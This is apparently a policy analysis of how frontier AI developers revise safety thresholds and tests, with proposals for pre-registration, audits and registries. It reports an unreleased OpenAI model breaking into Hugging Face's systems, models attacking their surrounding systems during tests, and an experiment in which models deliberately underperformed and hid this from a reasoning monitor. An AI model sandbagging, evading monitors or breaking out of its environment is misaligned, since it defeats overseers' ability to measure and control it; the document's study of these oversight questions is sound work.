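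On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but acknowledged that ruling this out had come to depend heavily on judgment. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped that threshold in its new policy and kept a much higher one, which concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

Anthropic avoided little by making the change, although the timing looks bad. If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it was handling the risk that the model might pursue harmful goals of its own. The company had already written such a report for Opus 4.6, and the new policy requires regular risk reports regardless of what its models can do. Outsiders mainly lost an early warning. Anthropic's current policy includes a note that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds that are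 easier to measure.

Anthropic has since edited the higher threshold as well. In February 2026 the test was whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April the company specified that this meant progress in what AI systems can do, not in how productive researchers are. In July it excluded cases where progress is faster only than it would have been without AI's help. Suppose AI systems have been gaining 10 points a year on some index, and a chip shortage would have cut this to 5, but AI research tools keep it at 10. The tools have doubled the rate of progress in that sense, but this does not meet the threshold under the July wording because progress is no faster than before.

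That wording suits Anthropic's purpose of detecting when AI progress becomes self-reinforcing. But both edits ruled out a reading under which a model would have crossed the threshold sooner, and the company made them while the share of its AI research led by Claude was rising steeply. If Anthropic had registered its wording and its measure of progress in February, each edit would have counted as a deviation, and readers could have compared it with what the company knew on that date.

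### The pledge to pause

The most criticised revision concerns what Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case.

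Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the company's unconditional pledge with a promise to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they provided weak evidence for persuading governments and other companies to act. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, the company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. For example, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition".

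The most persuasive of these reasons is that the requirements are hard for one company to meet alone. A company that has promised something it cannot do must eventually either stop development for good or break its promise, and Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Uncertain test results are a weaker reason, because a company can respond to them by adding safeguards early, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Competition is the weakest reason, because a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are continuing, and Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that they might.

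Anthropic at least made the change openly and before the pledge had required it to stop. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely still believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always described the policy as open to revision, so the dispute is partly about how much others can rely on a promise that the company may revise.

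Pre-registration would not have revealed this change, because Anthropic had changed neither a test nor a result. Outsiders learned of it from the announcement and could compare the two dated policies. Anthropic did not make the comparison easy, since its updates page offers marked-up copies for several small revisions but none for version 3.0, the largest.

### OpenAI's 2025 framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released its o3 model. The first version had covered persuasion, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes that version's Critical threshold for it, which a model would reach if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

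The new version left persuasion out. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle it through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework would cover only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. OpenAI's reasoning is stronger for the chatbots of 2025 than for models at the old Critical level, since a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests might well do damage on that scale.

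OpenAI also changed the conditions for release. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. Under the new rule, it could release a model at the High level if safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Part of the change concerned how OpenAI measured its safeguards. It had been repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now called flawed. This criticism is reasonable, because a model that refuses to answer a test question may still answer a determined attacker. But the new rule depends on a judgment about safeguards, which is harder for outsiders to check than a risk rating. OpenAI also wrote that it was removing the "medium" label because the level had no operational role, even though the old release limit had been set at that level.

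Another clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit what OpenAI can do, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. The announcement is the most important condition for outsiders, because they would learn from it that the company had used the clause.

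OpenAI listed these changes in a changelog, so nobody had to discover them. If it had already registered a persuasion test for its next model, dropping the persuasion category would also have left a registered test with no result. A company could avoid this by revising its framework before registering its tests.

### A threshold that held

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 is the best evidence that a published threshold can slow a company down. Some summaries of the episode put its events in the wrong order. The company's own posts give these dates:

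| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra had reached the Critical level |
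| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI therefore held back the large run for future versions of Astra, and restarted it four days before formally rating Astra as Critical. The two-week pause had a different main cause. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it followed an incident in which another of the company's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The 7 August pause followed most directly from the framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) limited that pause to activities that lacked the new controls.

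OpenAI judged Astra by essentially the same threshold it had published in 2025, and began to act when it could not rule out that the model had crossed it, without waiting for proof. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the resulting delays to research and a new monitoring system, which added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks.

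It is less clear whether OpenAI followed through on the consequence it had promised. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It instead continued smaller-scale training under controls it was still developing. OpenAI arguably complied, because work that met the new controls could continue once it had specified them. But it had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

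A registered plan would have been most useful for the decision to restart. OpenAI wanted stronger evidence that its models behaved as intended, but did not announce in August which results would be good enough. In one of its later tests, models could attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of simulated runs, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had published the test and a maximum acceptable rate before it had the scores.

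OpenAI kept a dated log of corrections to its report on Astra. Six days after the release, it used the log to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and how the test of attacks on surrounding systems related to that training. These clarifications gave readers reason to re-examine the perfect score.

### The charge of a "moving goalpost"

In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change in version 3.0 and that Google DeepMind reverse its "backsliding" on pausing.

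The companies' published reasons come closest to an answer. Anthropic maintains that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, and OpenAI says it would lower its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Axios's report on the index quoted a reply from only one company, Mistral, which was not among the four. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers who publish their models for others to adapt. Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks, and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns.

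The charge fits Anthropic well, because the company replaced an unconditional pledge with conditional ones. It fits OpenAI less well. The clause on rivals weakened OpenAI's promises, but in August the company slowed its own work without waiting for competitors to do the same. The panel could not consider this because the institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

"Moving goalpost" suggests a change to a threshold, but the panel's complaint is about the promised consequence. A developer could register every test, follow every plan exactly and still do what the panel criticised. The cases differ in what would have exposed them:

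| Change | What changed | Would a registered test have exposed it? | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's autonomy tasks, 2024 | Test | Yes | Anthropic disclosed it after the tests |
| Anthropic's entry-level research threshold, 2026 | Threshold | Yes, if registered before the change | New policy |
| Anthropic's security standard, 2025 | Consequence | No | Marked-up policy and changelog |
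| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2026 | Consequence | No | Announcement and new policy |
| OpenAI's persuasion category, 2025 | All three | Only if OpenAI had already filed a plan | Announcement and changelog |

Dated versions work only if developers keep them complete and available. Anthropic keeps old versions on its website and promises to record every change, but it may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders no chance to object beforehand. Independent archives would also help because a company can edit its own web pages.

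### Why honest developers change their tests

Tests become less informative as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biological tests. The company could no longer use those tests to argue that a model was safe, but a pass did not prove that the model was dangerous. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. OpenAI has retired two cybersecurity tests that no longer distinguished between strong models. A developer required to keep using such tests would learn almost nothing from them.

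Elicitation improves too, so a plan that freezes last year's prompts and tools may underestimate what a new model can do. OpenAI's framework treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as the minimum a model can do. Fixed schedules can also hinder elicitation. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its rounds of tests from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their methods. A longer interval could produce a harder test, even though outsiders might see it as a loosened standard.

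Models are also becoming better at recognising and manipulating tests. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. With a threshold of 75 per cent, they would have appeared safe. OpenAI then told the models to hide this from a monitor that read their written reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform in secret.

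Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result does not show that it underperforms without being told to. But a developer that finds signs of a model doing so halfway through a registered test should change the test. If the developer cannot find a better test, it can treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

### A rule for amendments

A good rule would therefore let developers change a registered test but make it hard for them to benefit from doing so. It could have three parts:

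1. The developer publishes each change with its date, the reason and the relevant scores that staff had seen by then. It can give hazardous details to a trusted third party instead.
2. The model report gives the result under both the old and the new criteria.
3. Once staff have seen any results, the developer may not loosen a criterion until an outside reviewer has examined the change and published an opinion.

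A change loosens a criterion if it makes a model more likely to count as safe, or weakens what the developer must do when a model does not. Raising the threshold in a test for a dangerous ability loosens the criterion, because a more capable model can then stay below it. "Any results" has to include scores from unfinished versions of the model, which can reveal the final score. The reviewer would not need a veto, because readers would at least know if a developer went ahead against the reviewer's advice.

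Waiting for a review could cause delays, especially when a test turns out to be faulty a week before a launch, but a developer would have to wait only when it wanted to relax a standard after seeing how its model had done. Outsiders have most reason to be suspicious of changes made at that point. The developer could tighten a criterion at any time without waiting, and could correct anything before the first results. If a fault made the old test impossible to score, the developer could report that result as missing and explain why.

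A developer could still loosen its standards between models. Suppose its last model scored 48 per cent against a threshold of 50, and it raises the threshold to 60 before testing the next one. It has no results for the new model, but it can easily guess that the score will be above 50. Reporting the result against both thresholds deals with this, because readers would see that the new model had crossed the old one.

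### Applying the rule to Astra's biological tests

OpenAI nearly followed such a rule when it replaced two of its three tests for the Critical level in biology with three new ones.

OpenAI only partially met the first part of the rule. It gave sensible reasons for retiring the two tests. The protein-binding test had revealed part of its answer. OpenAI had scored the DNA test against another AI system's predictions instead of laboratory results, so a model could have raised its score by copying that system's mistakes. But OpenAI didn't say when it decided on the new thresholds or what scores staff had seen by then.

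It fully met the second part, because it reported Astra's results on the retired tests as well.

Without the missing dates, it is impossible to tell whether the third part would have required a review. This makes little difference for Astra, since the old tests led to the same conclusion. OpenAI's survey of outside experts does not count as a review, because a reviewer would have to see Astra's scores and publish an opinion on the change.

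The rule would matter more for the next model, because OpenAI expects to change its thresholds again. Suppose Astra's successor scores 0.62 on the test about a virus used in gene therapy, where the threshold is 0.600, and OpenAI then decides that 0.65 would be better. OpenAI might be right, since the current figure is preliminary, but the rule would still require it to report that the model had crossed the threshold in force when testing began. It could not rely on the new threshold until an outside reviewer had published a view.

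## Legal duties and independent checks

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires developers to publish how many safety staff they have or to register test plans before seeing the results. But California and the European Union already require developers to disclose some changes to their safety frameworks, and a similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027. Six companies also made voluntary commitments when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026.

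| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Legal duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | September 2026, voluntary |
| Safety staffing | No figure | No figure | Adequate resources, no figure | A team of any size |
| Tests fixed in advance | No | No | Measurable risk levels, but no test plans | No |
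| Later changes exposed | Material changes to the framework | Material changes to the framework | Changes to the framework | No |
| Recipients | Public, state emergency office | Public, state financial regulator | EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public | The company's own board |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

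### California's SB 53

The main duties in SB 53 apply to *large frontier developers*, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess capability thresholds, how they use outside evaluators and how they make sure that staff follow the framework. The thresholds do not have to be numbers. A company could write that "a dedicated team" carries out its tests without giving the team's size.

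Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This resembles a deviation log, but it has two gaps. First, the company can delay publication. In May 2025, before the law existed, Anthropic published its narrower security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. SB 53 would have let it wait until about three weeks after the release. Second, the company makes the first judgment on whether a change is material, and Anthropic called its May 2025 change "minor".

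The other gap is that the duty covers only the framework, while developers usually keep their tests and pass marks elsewhere. OpenAI could replace all four of its pass marks for Critical biology without changing its Preparedness Framework, and SB 53 would not require it to explain why.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests.

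SB 53 could still support both disclosures, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company announced that 240 people tested its models for dangerous abilities but its payroll showed 90, the state's attorney general could argue that the company had misled the public, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer must also comply with its own framework, so a promise in it to register every dangerous-capability test in advance would be enforceable until the company changed it. ARI's objection that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new version would still apply, but the company would have to give a reason.

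Only the attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably deter a large company more than the penalty.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, the amended act requires large developers to publish a framework and justify material changes to it. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

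The earlier version had stronger testing requirements. Developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. An investigator could have compared these records with the model report, although the records would not have committed developers to a test in advance.

The amended Act creates an office for frontier AI within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will publish annual reports and can recover its costs from large developers, so its budget will not depend on any one company's goodwill. It would be a natural place to send a staffing table or a sealed test plan if the state later required them.

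### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of these. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that do not sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show compliance another way.

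The Code comes closer than either state law to requiring a staffing figure. Its safety and security chapter commits companies to giving adequate resources, including staff, money and computing power, to the people who manage severe risks. Evaluation teams must also have enough time, and the Code treats 20 business days as adequate for most tests. Unlike Belfield's proposal, the Code does not make testing times public.

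No company has to publish a headcount either. But the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can demand information it needs to check compliance, and the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer. The office could ask a developer about its safety staffing, much as the Commission asked X about its moderators.

The Code requires companies to define risk levels in measurable terms and to state when during development they will evaluate a model. They must send the AI Office their full framework and later updates, with a changelog that explains what changed and why. They must also send a model report, normally by the time of release, that explains why they consider the risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail.

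With both documents, the AI Office can check whether a company has applied the risk levels it set earlier. It cannot tell when the company chose the pass mark for a particular test, because the Code does not require a plan before testing starts. The public can check less, because companies have to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details.

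The possible fines are much larger than in the United States. A developer with annual turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million.

### Whether federal action has displaced the state laws

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 remains binding unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

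Two later federal measures did neither. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes an order of 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked President Biden's scheme, which required developers to report safety test results to the government. The White House Accord also creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so it leaves existing state duties in place.

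### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It sets out four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, and have an independent auditor or evaluator assess it too. An independent committee of the board then receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

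The companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce technical controls, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

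Neither the four layers nor the new dates require a company to report the size of its safety team or file test plans with anyone. The team and the auditor report to the company's own board. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's task force told companies to disclose incidents, which is a narrower request.

A company could therefore meet the first deadline without adding any safety staff. The accord's team checks other people's controls, so a developer could move ten researchers into it and truthfully announce a new safety team. A staffing table with a line for reclassified staff would show where they came from. The deadline probably matters most for xAI, where the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

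The auditor deadline is also easy to meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work, so a contract signed on 31 December would be enough. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord's text, the measures might eventually become law.

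The accord could still help with both disclosures, because each signatory will have an outside auditor under contract. A company could extend that contract to include checking whether its published staffing figure matches its records and whether its tests followed the registered plans.

### Checking a staffing figure

To answer the first question, an auditor would need payroll records, contractors' invoices, the organisation chart and some access to project records. Payroll data revealed inflated staffing figures at US nursing homes, but job titles there were mostly enough to determine who counted towards the figures. At an AI developer, the auditor would also have to check what work people do.

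To check the hypothetical company's report that 240 of its 8,000 staff are safety staff, the auditor would first confirm that all 240 were employed on the reporting date and add up their contracted hours. It could then draw 60 names at random and use project records and short interviews to establish whether each person mainly worked on safety under the company's published definition.

If 12 of the 60 sampled did not fit the definition, the best estimate would be that a fifth of the 240 were wrongly classified. The true count would then be about 192, and the safety share would fall from 3.0 to 2.4 per cent. With a sample of this size, the number wrongly classified could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 75. If all 60 fitted the definition, the auditor could be fairly confident that no more than about 12 of the 240 did not.

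A check like this could catch a company that labelled product work as safety work. The auditor would also need the previous year's list to find people the company had reclassified. The auditor could publish its findings without naming anyone.

### Evaluators inside the company

Checking a test plan takes a different kind of access, because comparing the plan with the results cannot reveal earlier private runs.

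Evaluators who work inside the company could detect many of these. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier developers, as part of a plan that also included compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. To check pre-registration, the evaluators would mainly need to read the company's computing job records. If a developer registered its virology test on 10 March but the records showed the same questions running five times on 6 March, the evaluators would know the registration came too late.

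The evaluators could also observe undocumented facts, such as whether the testing team got the two weeks promised in the plan. But a determined company could hide a test from them by running it on rented computers, so they would also need access to its cloud-computing bills.

Outside evaluators are limited because the company controls what they can see and publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October 2026 assessment showed. Embedded evaluators would therefore need a contract, or preferably a law, that lets them report to a regulator without the company's approval and protects them from being replaced for doing so. They may also grow reluctant to criticise a team after sharing an office with it for years, which is a reason to rotate them.

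### A registry for sealed plans

A registry could give each sealed plan a public number and date. Its staff would need only the plans and the results, not access to the model or the company's computers, to confirm that the developer had applied its registered decision rules.

The registry would need the right to disclose when a developer's reported results don't match its filed plans. Suppose a developer filed five evaluation plans for one model and reported results for four. The registry could state that the fifth had no reported result without revealing that it concerned a pathogen. If the registry needed the developer's permission, the developer could refuse, and the public might learn only about the evaluations that went well.

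The EU's AI Office already receives confidential frameworks and model reports, so it could take test plans with little extra work. The British and American government testing institutes have more experience running such tests, but they depend on developers for early access to models and may hesitate to embarrass them. A body that only keeps records would have less reason to hesitate because it wouldn't need that access.

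### The companies' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an AI safety standards body that would operate without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Such a body could write a shared definition of safety research, which would make the three companies' staffing figures comparable for the first time. The companies know better than outsiders where safety research becomes product work. The body could also write a common template for test plans. Its standards might gain some legal weight in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices into their frameworks.

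A body created by the companies would be a poor choice to verify their figures, since it would be judging its own founders. In accounting, one body writes the rules and other firms check the accounts. The companies also share an interest in a definition generous enough to make all three look good, so outsiders should be able to comment on the definition before it is final.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

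Employees know who works on safety and when an evaluation's pass mark changed, information that everyone else would have to negotiate to see. But two disputes at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how difficult it is for outsiders to rely on employees.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

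The researchers disputed this in an open letter on 8 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said "talking to METR" was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

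Both accounts could be largely true, because an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share. OpenAI has not said what the information was, so outsiders can't judge. After the dismissals, Joshua Achiam, the company's former chief futurist, accepted that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets but argued that the type of information was crucial, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿.

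The effect on other staff may matter more than who was right. The researchers wrote that communications about the case had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company. Embedded evaluators would learn much less from employees who were unsure what they could say. A written list of what staff may share would protect employees, who would know the limits, and the company, which could point to the rule that somebody had broken.

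SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The law does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, even when the company has invited it in. California could extend the law to cover reports to approved auditors and evaluators. Whether the law would have helped any of the three researchers depends on facts that are not public.

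### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI at about the same time and argued in an essay in The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken. He repeated the charge to NPR (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). According to 爱范儿, Robinson had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

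Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay, taking the quotations from TechCrunch. Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider larger changes. He also wrote that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down.

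A headcount would not have revealed this second problem, since it doesn't include people's backgrounds. The EU requires large platforms to describe their moderators' qualifications, and a staffing table for AI developers could include a similar line on staff experience in other high-risk industries. Publishing the hours spent testing each model would give some information about the first problem.

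OpenAI responded that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators. Its handling of Astra in August supports part of this reply.

The essay was informative, but outsiders could not have counted on it, because Robinson published it only after leaving and most people who leave say nothing. He also acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, which gave readers reason to question his motives. Some commentators wanted people who resign over AI safety to disclose how much company stock they had held or sold. None of this makes his account wrong, but it shows why disputes about culture rarely end in agreement on the facts.

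Registered plans and regular staffing figures would reduce the burden on people like Robinson. An employee who knew that a test had departed from its plan could give the attorney general the plan's number and the date, without passing on the test questions or describing the model. The attorney general could then ask the registry for the plan.

### The cost of checking

Auditing the staffing figure would be a small burden, though critics can reasonably object that audits take staff away from safety work, especially at a company whose testers are already short of time. If each of the 60 checks took an hour and the auditor charged $500 an hour, the sample would cost $30,000. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has said that reviewing its records for unintended activity by its AI agents costs more than $500,000 a day, so the sample would cost less than an hour and a half of that review.

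Checking test plans takes more work, because the reviewer has to understand the tests. The COMPare team needed up to seven hours to check each medical trial, and an AI developer may run dozens of tests on one model. A sensible compromise would be to check every test that bears on a capability threshold and a random sample of the rest. Embedded evaluators would take even more work, which is a reason to reserve them for the few largest developers. SB 53 already uses a revenue cutoff of $500 million to identify large developers.

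### Confidential material

Auditors and registries can handle test plans that are too sensitive to publish. It is harder to stop a company from calling information sensitive when it is merely embarrassing. For research papers, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that reviewers should be able to challenge the label. A confidential panel would examine the withheld material and could require the researchers to publish it if the panel decided it was not sensitive.

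SB 53 has a weaker version of this idea. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore discover later that a company had redacted harmless information, but nobody has to check the redactions when the company publishes.

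Existing practice suggests that outside review does not remove the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, as the most cooperative case they could find. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British organisations evaluated the model independently, but important sections of the risk assessment were redacted and outsiders could not repeat the safety tests.

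### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and a company can choose a firm known for leniency. Having the auditor report to an independent board committee helps a little, because the auditor then deals with people other than the managers whose work it is reviewing, but the committee is still part of the company.

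Good experimental evidence shows that who pays auditors affects how accurately they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 plants. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat a sample of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant wrongly, and the plants reduced their pollution.

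Random assignment would be difficult in frontier AI, where few firms have the necessary expertise and some of them already work for the developers. A central fund would be easier, and it could be financed by charging large developers, as New York plans to do for its new office.

Repeat checks are the part of the experiment that best suits these two disclosures, because a second auditor could draw another 60 names from the same payroll, or compare the same test plan with the same results, and should reach nearly the same answer. An auditor's opinion on whether a model is safe is much harder to check this way. Companies that hire auditors under the accord could agree now to let a second firm, chosen by somebody else, repeat part of the work.
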